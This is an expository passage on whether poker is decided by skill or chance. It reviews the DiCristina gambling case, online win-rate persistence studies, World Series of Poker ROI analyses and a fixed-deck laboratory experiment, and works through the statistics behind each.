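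Part of the difference may come from the choice of players. Heeb included people with short records and put those with too little data in the lowest skill group. David DeRosa, the government's expert, objected that some of these might be good players who quit after an unlucky start, which would make the low-skill group look worse than it was. Heeb replied that people who play a few hands and leave are almost always weak players, and that they had little weight in the simulation. Potter van Loon and colleagues excluded people with fewer than 1,000 hands, which has the opposite effect because it removes many of the weakest players.

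DeRosa also argued that the right unit was a single hand, since a poker player can leave after any hand. At 30 hands an hour, the 1,399 hands would take more than 46 hours. Heeb answered that every hand involves skill, and that the large numbers are needed only to prove it statistically. That is a fair reply about whether skill exists, but the predominance test is about how much skill contributes to the outcome, and by the 75% rule this depends on how many hands count as one contest.

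Judge Weinstein took predominance to mean that skill accounts for more than 50% of the outcome, and accepted that Heeb had shown this for as few as 240 hands. He thought people would play that many in a single session at Lawrence Dicristina's poker room. One witness usually stayed for four or five hours, which is 120 to 150 hands at Heeb's rate of 30 an hour. That player would have needed about two nights to reach 240, though the games sometimes went on until six or seven in the morning.

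Weinstein based his ruling on the statistics and on his view that the federal gambling law was ambiguous. He reasoned that a court should resolve such an ambiguity in favour of the defendant. The government therefore had to show that chance predominates, and it had offered no competing analysis. Weinstein wrote that Dicristina would have won even if the expert evidence had been evenly balanced.

In August 2013, the appeals court reversed the decision and ordered the trial court to reinstate the jury's guilty verdict. Judge Straub called the question of skill or chance "inapposite", meaning irrelevant to the appeal. The court held that the federal law applies to a gambling business that breaks state law, involves at least five people, and either runs for more than 30 days or takes in $2,000 in a single day. Nobody in the appeal disputed that poker counts as gambling in New York, where a material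 degree of chance is enough.

Dicristina then asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. In *Brief for the United States in Opposition*, government lawyers Verrilli, Raman and Meisler argued that the appeals court was right and that the case wasn't ready for review because Dicristina still had to be sentenced. The Supreme Court declined to hear it in February 2014 (SCOTUSblog, *DiCristina v. United States*).

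## Whether winners keep winning in online poker

Thresholds measured in hands depend on which players are chosen, the confidence level and how "half" is defined. A simpler test is whether the people who win in one period win again in the next. Potter van Loon and colleagues ran this test on their year of online hands.

### The test step by step

The 76.9 million hands had an average of 5.9 players each, which gives 456 million individual results. The hands come from no-limit hold'em cash games with big blinds of $0.25, $2 and $10, played between October 2009 and September 2010. The researchers used the first six months to rank the players and the last six to measure their performance.

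As in the simulations, the researchers included only players with at least 1,000 hands in the first half, which left 36,570 players with a median of 2,245 hands. They sorted these players by win rate into ten equal groups (deciles) and checked how each decile did in the second half, when 20,632 of the players appeared again. They set no minimum for the second half because a minimum would have removed people who lost and stopped early.

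If only chance mattered, all ten deciles would have the same expected result in the second half. A player from any decile would also have a 10% chance of landing in each decile of a new ranking.

In the first half, the top decile won 32.7 bb/100 and the bottom decile lost 36.1, with every hand counting equally. In the second half, the same top decile won 5.1 and the same bottom decile lost 5.9. This gap of 11.0 bb/100 is more than 12 standard errors from zero, so luck is not a plausible explanation for it. But it is only 16% of the first-half gap, so most of the difference between the best and worst first-half records was luck.

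The figures are very different if every player counts equally, however little they played. On average, the top decile then lost 23.0 bb/100 in the second half, the bottom decile lost 42.5, and the players in between also lost. Although one player's winnings are another's losses, all these groups can lose on average when people stop playing after a loss.

Suppose a gambler bets one unit on a fair coin toss, stops if it loses, and otherwise bets one unit on a second toss. Half the time they lose the first toss and finish with a rate of −1 unit per toss. A quarter of the time they win both tosses, for a rate of +1, and a quarter of the time they break even. Their expected total is zero, but their rate averages −0.25 units per toss, because a second toss can lower the rate after a win, but they never make the second toss that could raise it after a loss.

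The poker data have the same pattern. The 19% of returning players with fewer than 100 hands in the second half lost an average of 79.9 bb/100, while the rest lost 4.6. Dividing a group's total winnings by its total hands avoids the problem, because it counts every hand equally. In a game of pure chance without fees, a player with limited money has an expected total of zero, whatever rule they use to decide when to stop. Losers running out of money therefore can't easily explain the gap of 11.0 bb/100.

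When every hand is weighted equally, eight of the ten deciles won money in the second half. Winnings across all hands in the database average zero by definition, so these regular players were winning from people who had played less.

### Why raw win rates mislead

When the researchers ranked the returning players again by their second-half win rates, 13.6% of the original top decile were still in the top decile, more than the 10% expected from chance. But 12.3% had fallen to the bottom decile.

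Wild players and infrequent players cause this odd result because their win rates vary the most. A ranking by win rate puts a player who won 500 big blinds over 1,000 hands (50 bb/100) above one who won 40,000 over 100,000 hands (40 bb/100), although the second record is far stronger evidence of skill.

This is why Potter van Loon and colleagues prefer the adjusted ranking from their simulations, which uses the win rate divided by its standard error:

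adjusted score = B / (s × √n)

Here B is the player's total winnings in big blinds, s is the standard deviation of that player's winnings per hand, and n is the number of hands. If both players in the example have a standard deviation of 8.5, the first scores 1.9 and the second 14.9.

| Place in the first half | Ranking method | In the top 10% in the second half | In the bottom 10% in the second half |
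|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | Raw win rate | 13.6% | 12.3% |
| Bottom 10% | Raw win rate | 11.2% | 19.6% |
| Top 10% | Adjusted score | 20.7% | 5.4% |
| Bottom 10% | Adjusted score | 5.2% | 18.5% |
| Top 1% | Adjusted score | 32.8% | 3.4% |
| Bottom 1% | Adjusted score | 2.7% | 32.0% |

With the adjusted score, players from the top decile were almost four times as likely to stay there as to fall to the bottom. Of the players in the top 1%, 11.4% finished there again, over 11 times the share expected by chance.

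With the adjusted ranking, second-half win rates also fell with every decile, from 6.2 bb/100 for the top to −3.9 for the bottom, counting every hand equally. Half of that drop came between the ninth decile, which won 1.2, and the tenth, so the worst regular players stood out from the rest much more clearly than the best did.

The adjusted score is an imperfect measure of skill because it also depends on how much someone plays. If a player has a real edge, their expected score grows with the square root of the number of hands, so someone who wins a little per hand over hundreds of thousands of hands in both periods will be near the top of both rankings. The 20.7% therefore reflects stable playing habits as well as stable edges. This matters less for the test of pure chance, since playing more doesn't raise the expected score of someone with no edge.

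### Tiny correlations and real skill

For individual players, the link between the two halves looks very weak. Across the three stakes levels, the correlation between players' ranks in the two halves ranged from 0.07 to 0.10 for raw win rates and from 0.09 to 0.15 for adjusted scores. First-half results explained only 2.2% of the variation in second-half results for raw win rates and 4.9% for adjusted scores.

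These numbers seem to suggest that skill hardly matters, but they compare records, and each record contains a lot of luck. When edges are stable but the two records differ in length, the expected correlation is

correlation = √(reliability of first record × reliability of second record)

The median returning player had 2,526 hands in the first half and 717 in the second. If players' true win rates had a standard deviation of 7 bb/100 and never changed, and the standard deviation per hand were 8.5 big blinds, it would take about 14,700 hands for a record to reach a reliability of one half. The two median records would have reliabilities of about 15% and 5%, giving an expected correlation between the halves of 0.08. A correlation near 0.1 is therefore compatible with perfectly stable skill.

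*Batting Average as the Product of Two Rates* (2026) reports a median correlation of 0.44 between baseball hitters' batting averages in consecutive seasons. Under the same assumptions, poker players would need to play about 11,600 hands in each of two periods for their results to be as strongly correlated.

The baseball study also splits batting average into two parts. One of them, how well a hitter avoids striking out, has a median correlation of 0.86 from one season to the next, much higher than batting average itself. Poker also has measures of style that depend less on luck than winnings do. One is tightness, the share of hands in which a player does *not* voluntarily put money in during the first betting round. After 1,000 hands, the standard error of that share is at most 1.6 percentage points, while the standard error of a win rate is about 27 bb/100.

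In the poker data, players who were one standard deviation tighter than average in the first half won about 2 bb/100 more in the second. Aggressive players, who bet and raise more than they call, also did better. Tightness predicted second-half win rates less well than past win rates did, because it is a less direct measure of skill. Past results, number of hands, tightness, aggressiveness and a tournament rating together explained 3.3% of the variation in win rates and 8.1% of the variation in adjusted scores.

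#### Correcting for luck in both records

In an ordinary regression, an extra 10 bb/100 in the first half predicts only an extra 1.7 bb/100 in the second, a slope of 0.167. This slope is sensible for forecasting results, but it understates how stable skill is because luck in the first-half results flattens it, an effect called attenuation.

Potter van Loon and colleagues corrected for random error in both records with Deming regression. The slope rose to 1.39 for win rates and 1.16 for adjusted scores. The researchers attribute the slopes above one, which would otherwise mean that the gaps between players were widening, to players who ran out of money. When they counted the same number of hands for everyone in both periods, the slopes were between 0.86 and 1.11. They concluded that skill differences are close to constant over time.

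The slopes alone can't support a conclusion that strong. If the two sets of records contain equal amounts of luck and are equally spread out, the standard Deming formula gives a slope of exactly one, however weak the positive correlation between them. A slope near one therefore suggests that the spread of skill stayed about the same, but individual players could still have become better or worse.

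A more direct check compares the measured carry-over with what unchanging skill would produce. *Drafting for the Players* (2026) does this for a team video game in which each player picks a character. Among players with 60 to 119 past games on a character, 30% of a past record carried over to the next game, while unchanging skill would have given 38%. The ratio of measured to expected carry-over was about 0.8 for nearly all lengths of record and reached one only for players with at least 800 games. Most of the real advantage in that game therefore lasted, but some of it faded.

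#### Pooling the players

To reduce the effect of luck, the researchers also divided the players into 100 groups based on first-half performance and treated each group as one player. Each group averaged about 2.1 million hands in the first half and 1.0 million in the second. First-half results now explained 66.7% of the variation in second-half win rates, and 80.1% for adjusted scores.

Pooling made the pattern visible by averaging out nearly all the luck in the second half, but it didn't make skill more important. A group also differs from a real player with 2.1 million hands, because its members were grouped by their first-half results, which were partly luck. The top decile won 32.7 bb/100 over at least 3.7 million hands and then fell to 5.1. For one player with that many hands, the standard error would be below 0.5 bb/100, so a fall that large would almost certainly mean that their edge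 had shrunk. The 67% and 80% show that past results are related to future results in an orderly way, but not how much of one person's winnings comes from skill.

### Running out of money, dropping out and changing stakes

Under pure chance, results in two periods are unrelated only if players have enough money to keep playing. Someone with a small budget may lose it quickly and stop with a very low win rate, and may do the same in the next period. If other players have large budgets, win rates in the two periods will be correlated even though nobody has any skill. Losses in the first period can strengthen the correlation by leaving less money for the second.

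To rule this out, Potter van Loon and colleagues compared the first 1,000 hands with the next 1,000 for every player who had at least 2,000 in the whole year. They repeated this with 5,000 and 10,000 hands. The last column of the table shows an estimate of how much true win rates varied, assuming that players' edges stayed the same and the standard deviation per hand was 8.5 big blinds.

| Hands in each part | Players | Slope for win rates | Variation explained | Implied standard deviation of true win rates |
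|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 31,991 | 0.066 | 0.5% | 7 bb/100 |
| 5,000 | 7,340 | 0.142 | 2.1% | 5 bb/100 |
| 10,000 | 3,464 | 0.152 | 2.5% | 4 bb/100 |

Past results still predicted future results in all three samples, and luck alone would produce slopes this large less than once in 1,000 tries. Requiring a minimum number of hands still selects players who didn't go broke, but that selection probably weakens the link. A player who loses heavily at first can stay in the sample only by avoiding further heavy losses, which makes early losers look better later on.

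The slope rises much less than it would if all three samples contained the same mix of players. With a spread of 7 bb/100, the slope should be about 0.4 at 10,000 hands. The researchers suggest that people who play many hands are more alike because losing players give up sooner, and the shrinking spread in the last column fits this.

Another problem is that 44% of the ranked players did not appear in the second half. Some had stopped playing, and others had moved to different stakes or played at tables that the data company didn't record. With the adjusted ranking, 64% of the top decile came back, compared with 57% of the bottom decile. This modest difference may hide some persistence. If the worst players in the bottom decile were the most likely to quit, those who stayed would make the group look better than it was.

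Players also choose when to end a session. Lambrecht (2023), in *Skill-Related Differences in Reference-Dependent Stopping*, studied this choice in two-player online tournaments, because cash-game players can join or leave mid-contest, for instance once a weak opponent has lost everything. Most frequent players in the study had no clear stopping habit. Among those who did, weaker players tended to stop when behind and stronger ones when ahead.

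If cash-game players have the same habits, weak players' bad sessions and strong players' good sessions will both tend to be short. An average that gives each session equal weight would then exaggerate the difference in skill. Lambrecht also found that players who tended to stop when ahead had expected profits 30% to 50% lower when they were behind. Their edge changed within a session, but most of the calculations for poker treat a player's edge as constant.

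Self-selection into stakes, by contrast, makes persistence harder to see, because players who do well may move up and face stronger opponents. Skill ratings were also closer together at higher stakes in Lambrecht's *Measuring skill and chance in different versions of Poker* (2020).

In the 2015 data, players played 96% of hands at their usual stakes, and differences in win rate persisted at each of the three levels. Players in the top decile by raw win rate later outperformed those in the bottom decile by 8.1 bb/100 at the lowest stakes, 9.0 at the middle level and 7.7 at the highest. The pattern also appeared in every pair of consecutive quarters.

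We can't tell from persistent winning alone what gives a player a lasting advantage. Under the broad definition of skill as anything other than chance, finding weak opponents counts as skill, just as playing the cards well does, and so would undetected cheating.

### Learning and quitting

The regulars may have won from occasional players because practice had made them better, or because weak players had quit before becoming regulars. A single year of data makes it hard to separate these explanations. In *The dominance of skill in online poker*, Hergueux and Smagghue followed the same players for 40 consecutive months and found evidence that players improved with experience and that their initial ability affected whether they quit.

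Hergueux and Smagghue estimate that a novice needs at least seven months of full-time training to acquire the basic skills of the most experienced players. At 40 hours a week and 75 hands an hour, that is about 90,000 hands at one table. Skill can decide who wins over far fewer hands, since the better group in the 2015 simulations was ahead 75% of the time after 1,471.

Players can learn even if the differences in skill between them stay nearly constant. Win rates stay the same if everyone improves equally, and the 2015 study left out most beginners.

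These findings help explain why Hergueux and Smagghue focus on whether skilled players dominate the game. The 2015 data are consistent with a few regulars dominating it. The most active 1% of players accounted for 58.5% of all hands, and 12% accounted for 90%. But frequent players aren't necessarily skilled, and skilled players can dominate a game even when most of its customers are unskilled and lose. Hergueux and Smagghue conclude that research on online poker could move on from whether it should be legal to how to regulate it.

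### Newer tests and what they measure

Some later studies report much stronger persistence, but they don't always measure winnings. In *Online Poker and Rummy*, Kaur, Tripathi and colleagues (2023) used data from the All India Gaming Federation, an industry body. For poker players with at least 30 games in both December 2022 and January 2023, they found a correlation of 0.904 between the two months, which they interpret as persistent skill.

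Their "win rate" is the share of games a player won, regardless of the amount of money. Someone who rarely folds will win more pots than a careful player but may still lose more money. The share of pots won therefore depends heavily on style, and a stable style is enough to produce a high correlation, so the 0.904 is not comparable with the correlations of about 0.1 for winnings.

In rummy, a card game in which players collect sets and sequences, the same study found a correlation of 0.14 between win rates for people with at least 30 games and 0.23 for those with at least 100. Attenuation would produce this pattern, since luck affects longer records less. The number of points lost in losing hands was much more stable, with correlations of 0.64 and 0.77.

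Banerjee, Maitra and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test in *Skill vs. Chance Quantification for Popular Card & Board Games*, using data from an Indian gaming company. They predicted each player's win rate in the second half of their games from their win rate in the first half and their experience. These two factors explained 1.3% of the variation among 20,000 rummy players. For Teen Patti, a three-card relative of poker, they explained 3.8% in the regular version and 11.6% in the no-limit version.

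Banerjee and colleagues nevertheless rank Teen Patti below rummy for skill, because their score emphasises improvement with experience and they found little sign of it there. The definition of skill used for poker includes any lasting advantage, whether or not the player learned it. But Teen Patti players can fold too, so playing style may again explain some of the persistence in their share of wins.

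Football pools avoid this difficulty, because a prediction is either right or wrong. *Gamblers Learn from Experience* (2020) studied 6,953 people who bet on football jackpots in at least two consecutive weeks. Those who predicted more matches correctly one week tended to do so the next, after adjusting for how many tickets they had bought earlier. The study attributes this to differences in ability.

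## Tournaments and players named in advance

In a tournament, most of the prize money goes to a few players, so a player's record depends heavily on a handful of results. Levitt and Miles (2011), in *The Role of Skill Versus Luck in Poker*, give figures from the World Series of Poker, a series of tournaments held in Las Vegas every summer. About 90% of the entrants in each event lose their whole entry fee. Players who finish just high enough for a prize get roughly twice their fee. In one typical event, 200th place paid about $2,700, 100th place paid $3,000 and first place paid $571,000.

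The usual measure of a tournament player's results is return on investment (ROI), the net winnings divided by the entry fees. Someone who pays $11,000 in fees and wins $15,000 has an ROI of 36%. The average ROI is negative because the venue keeps part of the fees (7.5% at the 2010 World Series).

*Poker variance in tournaments*, from the training site Poker Academy, reports simulations of careers of 1,000 tournaments. The standard deviation of a single result rose with the number of entrants but hardly depended on how good the player was. The last two columns of the table apply the earlier formulas to a player with a true ROI of 20%.

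| Entrants | Standard deviation of one result (entry fees) | CRF | Tournaments for a test at the 5% level with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.7 | 340 | 2,700 |
| 500 | 7.2 | 1,300 | 10,000 |
| 2,000 | 11.9 | 3,500 | 28,000 |

After 1,000 tournaments with 2,000 entrants each, a third of the players with an ROI of 20% were still behind. If their results had followed a normal distribution with the same average and standard deviation, 30% would have been behind. The professional gambler Steve Zolotow warns in Card Player's *Variance* against using tools built for normal distributions on poker results. A typical tournament record has a huge number of small losses, some small wins and a few big ones.

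Real records are just as unstable. The Hendon Mob's *Return on Investment*, an article on a poker website, reports that Chris Moorman, one of the most successful online tournament players, had an ROI of 56.7% over 11,691 tournaments on one site and 33.0% over 12,779 on another. If the standard deviation was about 12 entry fees, each figure has a standard error of about 11 percentage points. The gap between them is then only about 1.5 times its own standard error, so luck could easily explain it, even after more than 24,000 tournaments.

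### The last 18 players

Until 2010, researchers had no complete lists of who had entered the big live tournaments. They could see who finished near the top, but a player who did so often might have been skilled or have entered a lot of tournaments.

In *Poker Superstars*, Croson, Fishman and Pope (2008) got around this by treating the last 18 players in each tournament as a small tournament of their own. They collected data on 81 hold'em tournaments from 2001 to 2005 with entry fees of at least $3,000, in which 899 different players finished in the top 18 at least once. They then tested whether a player's earlier top-18 finishes predicted their place, from 1st to 18th, in the current tournament.

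All three measures of players' past results predicted where they finished. Players who had reached the top 18 before finished 0.78 places higher on average than those who hadn't. Each earlier top-18 finish was associated with finishing 0.22 places higher, and each one-place improvement in a player's average earlier finish with finishing 0.20 places higher. These effects are statistically significant but small, and none of the measures explained more than 2.8% of the variation in finishing places.

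For comparison, Croson and colleagues ran the same analysis on 48 professional golf tournaments from 2005. In golf, an earlier top-18 finish was associated with finishing 1.42 places better, and each additional one with a further 0.22 places. Neither figure differed significantly from the corresponding poker figure. The average earlier finish predicted results significantly better in poker than in golf. The researchers concluded that differences in skill among top poker players are similar to those among top golfers.

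The data are too weak to establish that. The first golf effect is nearly twice the poker effect, but the difference of 0.64 places has a standard error of about 0.47. The true effect in golf could be anywhere from slightly smaller than in poker to more than 1.5 places larger.

Looking only at the last 18 players also leaves out much of the skill in golf, because good golfers show their ability by getting that far. Luck also greatly affects the order of the leaders. Connolly and Rendleman, in *What It Takes*, estimate that winning a typical four-round event on the main American tour takes about 10 strokes of good luck. Almost everyone who finishes in the top 25 to 30 has played better than their estimated skill would predict. Poker therefore resembles golf at a stage where golf is also hard to predict.

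### When risk looks like skill

Levitt and Miles raise several objections to this method. One is that more than two-thirds of the players appear only once and so provide no information about whether success lasts. Another is that a willingness to take risks can look like skill when a study includes only the players who got far.

Suppose two players are equally good. One plays cautiously and reaches the last 18 in 10% of tournaments, with an average number of chips. The other gambles early and gets there only 5% of the time, but with twice as many chips. *The Independent Chip Model and Risk Aversion* (2009) gives the standard rule that, among players of equal ability, a player's chance of finishing first equals their share of all the chips. The cautious player wins 10% × 1/18 of all tournaments and the gambler wins 5% × 2/18, so each wins one in 180. But among the last 18, the gambler wins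 one time in nine and the cautious player one in 18, so the gambler will keep looking better over repeated tournaments if both keep their style.

Levitt and Miles think professionals are more likely to gamble like this, because they know an occasional win matters far more to their profits than a series of small prizes. An amateur who enters a few events a year may care more about being able to say they won prize money. Lee (2004), in *Prize and Risk-Taking Strategy in Tournaments*, found that professionals on the televised World Poker Tour adjust their risks to the prizes on offer.

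The bias probably affects the three measures differently. It distorts the third directly, because gamblers' average finish among the last 18 overstates their skill. The other two depend on how often a player reaches the last 18, which gamblers do less often than equally good cautious players. Those two measures would exaggerate skill only if the gamblers also entered many more tournaments, as professionals tend to.

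A large pile of chips is also weak evidence of skill. In *Universal statistical properties of poker tournaments*, the physicist Clément Sire simulated tournaments between equally good players. The spread of chips among the surviving players closely matched the spread in 20 online tournaments and four World Poker Tour events. The real players may still have differed in skill, because the model predicts how unequal the piles will be but not who will hold the largest.

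### Naming the players first

In 2010, complete lists of entrants became available for all 57 events at the World Series, so Levitt and Miles could calculate the ROI of every entrant, including those who won nothing. They classed players as highly skilled if they were on at least one of six lists drawn from information available before the first event. Three were top-250 rankings for 2009 from poker magazines and a website. The others covered players with ranking points from the World Poker Tour, the 250 biggest money winners at the 2009 World Series, and everyone who had ever won a World Series event.

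Of the 32,496 players, 720 were on a list. They entered about 12 events each, compared with two for everyone else, and so accounted for 12% of all entries.

| Group | Players | ROI | ROI without the Main Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| On at least one list | 720 | 30.5% | 9.8% |
| On no list | 31,776 | −15.6% | −13.8% |
| *BLUFF* magazine top 250 | 236 | 36.3% | 3.2% |
| PokerPages.com top 250 | 220 | 29.0% | 14.2% |
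| *Card Player* magazine top 250 | 209 | 8.8% | 10.2% |
| World Poker Tour points | 86 | 18.8% | 12.4% |
| Top money winners in 2009 | 232 | 8.0% | 6.5% |
| Past World Series winners | 311 | −14.3% | −16.3% |

The six lists overlap, and the player counts cover all 57 events. The last column excludes the Main Event, a $10,000 tournament that took in 36% of all entry fees.

Naming the players first removes the advantage of hindsight. Many of them were probably on a list partly because they had been lucky in 2009, but that luck couldn't help them in 2010. If tournaments were pure chance, both groups would have had an expected ROI of about −7.5%, the venue's share.

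The Hendon Mob's article shows what happens when players are not named in advance. It combines the results of the top 20 players in an all-time English ranking, an admittedly biased sample, and finds an ROI of 258% over 666 live tournaments. Leaving out one player lowers the figure to 212%.

The lists don't have to be accurate for the test to work. If they include some weak players and miss some strong ones, the two groups become more alike and the expected gap shrinks. Levitt and Miles therefore regard their estimates as a lower bound on the true amount of skill. That is right for the expected gap, but the gap in any one year can still overstate skill if the listed players happened to be lucky.

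The past winners are an exception. They lost 14.3% of their entry fees, hardly less than the unlisted players, so a study using only this list would have found almost no difference in ROI. One explanation is that a title could be many years old and might have come from a single lucky run. The figure is also imprecise, with a standard error of roughly 13 percentage points, so the group's true ROI could have been modestly positive.

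This exception also shows how much the findings can depend on the choice of lists. Researchers who already have the results could pick the lists that support their argument, even if every list is older than the results. Levitt and Miles reduce this worry by reporting all six lists separately, including the one that failed.

*Steven Levitt and Thomas Miles' "The Role of Skill Versus Luck"* (2011), a Hard-Boiled Poker blog post on the study, calls the selection of players fairly subjective and raises a separate concern about money. The listed players spent almost 10 times as much on entry fees as the others, and people with more money can play more events and take risks more freely. Playing more events doesn't raise a player's expected ROI, since the fees rise too. Being able to take good risks might raise it, but as a reader of the post replied, having more options helps only in a game where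 some choices are better than others.

### How strong the evidence is

Levitt and Miles describe the differences in ROI as "highly statistically significant". Their published standard deviations allow a rough check. Prize money had a standard deviation of $287,388 across the 720 listed players. Dividing this by √720 gives a standard error of about $10,700 for mean prize money, or 22% of the $49,481 that the average player spent on fees. Players who spent more presumably also won more, which would slightly reduce the error in the group's ROI, so its standard error is roughly 20 percentage points.

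The same calculation gives a standard error of about 7 points for the unlisted players. The 46-point gap between the groups is therefore about two standard errors from zero, just significant at the 5% level. Without the Main Event, the standard errors fall to about 13 and 4 points, but the gap also falls, to 24 points. This is about 1.8 standard errors from zero, just short of significance. If the true gap is 24 points, detecting it with 80% probability would take about two and a half such series.

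Even this check overstates how well the normal distribution fits, because the results depend so heavily on a few prizes. The Main Event provided $7.9 million of the listed players' total profit of $10.9 million. Its first prize was nearly $9 million, or 25% of the fees the listed players paid across all 57 events. Whether the winner is on a list therefore changes the group's ROI by about 25 percentage points.

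The number of times players made the money is better evidence, since it doesn't depend on the size of the prizes. After an adjustment for the sizes of the tournaments they entered, the listed players made the money 12% more often than average. They had 8,850 entries, each with about a 10% chance, so the standard error from luck is about 3%. The result is nearly four standard errors above what chance alone would produce.

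Cautious players can also finish in the paid places more often without earning more overall. But Levitt and Miles found signs that such caution is more common among less skilled players, so it probably doesn't explain the listed players' success. There is therefore good evidence that the listed players were better, but much weaker evidence about how much money their skill was worth.

### One player against another

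Levitt and Miles also paired each listed player with each unlisted player in the same tournament, and checked who finished higher whenever at least one of the two won prize money. The listed player did so in 54.9% of these pairs. Baseball teams that had reached the playoffs the season before won 55.7% of their games against teams that hadn't. Levitt and Miles argue that if baseball is a game of skill, poker might reasonably count as one too, and they contrast both with fund management, where past results predict little.

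Baseball is an easy benchmark to match, however, because the better team often loses. *How often does the best team win?* (2017) estimates that the better of two randomly chosen baseball teams typically has a 56% chance of winning at a neutral ground, the lowest figure among the four big North American leagues. Basketball has the highest, at 67%. *Randomness in Competitions* (2012) finds that, in a model with realistic numbers for baseball, the best team finishes a 162-game season with the best record only 31% of the time.

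The long season is an important reason skill shows in baseball. A team with a 55.7% chance of winning each game would win more than half of 162 games about 92% of the time. A listed poker player entered only about 12 tournaments in the summer of 2010. After 12 match-ups, a player with a 54.9% chance of winning each one would be ahead only 52% of the time and tied 21% of the time.

The coin arithmetic gives the number of match-ups needed for more confidence. If the better player wins each one with probability p, the number is

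n = z² × p × (1 − p) / (p − 0.5)²

Here z is the number of standard deviations by which the expected share of wins must exceed one half. With p = 0.549, the fraction is 103. For the better player to be ahead 75% of the time, z is 0.674 and n is about 47. For 97.5%, z is 1.96 and n is about 400.

These numbers are for independent match-ups, and a single tournament provides far fewer of those than it seems to. A player who goes out early loses to hundreds of opponents at once, but all those losses come from the same bad day. Any given pair of players gets at most one match-up per tournament, and under the rule Levitt and Miles used, it counts only if at least one of the two wins prize money. If each player wins prize money 10% of the time, about 19% of the tournaments they both enter will count. They would then need about 250 tournaments for 47 match-ups and about 2,100 for 400. At 57 events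 a year, two players who entered everything would need more than four summers to reach 47 match-ups and about 37 summers to reach 400. With complete finishing orders, every tournament they both entered would count, and they would need considerably less time.

Duersch and colleagues avoided the problem by using two-player tournaments, in which both players start with equal chips and play until one has them all. Their 2017 paper covers 194,032 such contests with an entry fee of $3.50. Among players with at least 100 contests, someone one standard deviation better than their opponent won 54.4% of the time and needed 59 contests to have a 75% chance of being ahead. Among all players, the figures were 50.9% and 1,405 contests. This number of contests is much higher partly because everyone starts with the same rating and the median player had only one contest, too few for a rating to move far.

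## Comparing experts with average players when the cards are fixed

In the games covered in the previous sections, players picked their own tables and stakes, stopped when they liked, and got whatever cards the shuffle produced. In a laboratory, researchers can decide who plays whom, for how long and with which cards. If strong and weak players get equally good cards, a difference in their winnings can't come from the deal.

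### Sixty hands with a prearranged deck

Four psychologists at the University of Bremen, Meyer, von Meduna, Brosowski and Hayer, published an experiment of this kind in 2012. They recruited 300 poker players through online advertisements and used a 27-item questionnaire to divide them into 150 "experts" and 150 "average" players. Three players from each group sat at each of 50 tables. Half of the tables played no-limit hold'em and half played fixed-limit.

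Hard-Boiled Poker's *More on Luck vs. Skill in Poker* (2012), a blog post summarising the full paper, gives the practical details. The blinds were €0.03 and €0.06, and each player had €10 to play with. The best players could also win prizes of up to €500. The players used computers and were separated from one another. They believed the deal was random and didn't know the game would stop after 60 hands.

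The researchers had arranged every card in advance. Neuroskeptic explains in *Is Poker A Game of Skill or Luck?* that one expert and one average player at each table got better-than-average cards, another pair got average cards and the third pair got poor ones. Each level of card quality therefore had 50 experts and 50 average players, or 25 of each in each of the game's two versions.

The experts did not finish with significantly more money than the average players, and the quality of the cards was the decisive factor. With poor cards, however, the experts lost considerably less. According to Neuroskeptic, they also won less with good cards, whereas Hard-Boiled Poker's reading was that they did slightly better with them. Neuroskeptic's account fits the overall result better. Players at a table can only win each other's money, so if the experts lost less with poor cards and the groups finished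 level, the experts must have done worse with good or average cards.

This pattern could just reflect caution. Someone who folds a lot saves money with poor cards but wins smaller pots with good ones. But a reader of Hard-Boiled Poker objected that if players with similarly poor cards get different results, their decisions must matter. The evidence for this is limited because the difference was significant at only one of the three levels of card quality. With three independent tests at the 5% level, luck alone produces at least one significant result 14% of the time.

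Meyer and colleagues concluded that "chance clearly dominates skill" and that poker should count as gambling, but their experiment can't show whether cards or skill matter more when the deal is random, because they set the size of both effects themselves. A player who gets better-than-average cards all session will usually win, and a more heavily stacked deck would have made the cards look even more important. The difference in skill depended on how they chose the experts. The experiment can still test whether cards and skill each matter.

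### Who the experts were

The questionnaire asked people how often they played, how successful they considered themselves and how much they thought about poker when they weren't playing. The study classed those who scored above the median as experts. Neuroskeptic objects that such questions measure enthusiasm and confidence more than skill. Meyer and colleagues acknowledged that they had not adequately tested the questionnaire's reliability and that the players had volunteered.

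Even a perfect questionnaire would have produced a modest gap, because dividing a group at its median puts many similar players on opposite sides. If skill follows a normal distribution, the averages of the two halves are 1.6 standard deviations apart. Among online players with at least 2,000 hands, true win rates seemed to have a standard deviation of about 7 bb/100. Splitting such a group perfectly by skill would give a gap of about 11 bb/100, or half that if the questionnaire's correlation with true skill were 0.5.

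Secretly fixing the cards may also have put the real experts at a disadvantage. The physicist Sean Carroll points out in *Poker Is a Game of Skill*, a post on his blog Preposterous Universe, that a crucial part of poker skill is knowing how likely different starting hands are. An expert who relied on the normal odds would have misjudged opponents who kept getting unusually good or bad cards. Telling the players would have caused a different problem, since they would probably have tried to work out who had the good cards.

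Carroll adds that the players had little chance to get to know their opponents. At a six-player table, 60 hands are only ten rounds. Some readers of Hard-Boiled Poker think the best players stand out mainly by adjusting to other players' weaknesses, and one also complained that people play more loosely for pennies. The prizes could also have encouraged risky play, because for someone with €10 to lose and up to €500 to gain by finishing near the top, a risky style makes sense even if it loses money on average.

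### The chance of noticing a difference

The most common objection is that 60 hands, which take about two hours in a cardroom and perhaps 15 minutes on a fast website, are far too few. *Poker as a Domain of Expertise* (Palomäki, Laakasuo and colleagues, 2020) illustrates how long luck can hide skill with a simulation of 900 players who all had a true win rate of 3 big blinds per 100 hands. With a big blind of €1, the luckiest player was more than €15,000 ahead after 200,000 hands, while the unluckiest was about €5,000 behind.

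Having many players partly makes up for the short session. To see how far this helps, suppose the experts' true win rate was 21 bb/100 higher than the average players', which is the gap Potter van Loon and colleagues found between the top and bottom 1% of online players. Over 60 hands, the typical expert would finish 12.6 big blinds ahead of the typical average player, or 76 cents at these stakes.

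With a standard deviation of 8.5 big blinds per hand, one player's total over 60 hands has a standard deviation of 8.5 × √60, or about 66 big blinds. (This fits the range of 70 to 90 per 100 hands that Palomäki and colleagues call typical.) Each version of the game had 75 experts and 75 average players, so the standard error of the difference between the two groups' averages is

66 × √(2/75) ≈ 10.8 big blinds

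The expected difference is then about 1.2 standard errors from zero, and a test at the 5% level would detect it about 22% of the time. Combining the two versions gives 150 players in each group and raises the detection rate to 38%.

Fixing the cards improves the odds of detecting a difference between experts and average players. If every group of players gets the same cards, the results for a particular seat vary only because people play those cards differently. How much of the usual variance this removes depends on how differently they play. Removing half of it increases power as much as doubling the number of players. The table shows the power for several possible reductions in variance.

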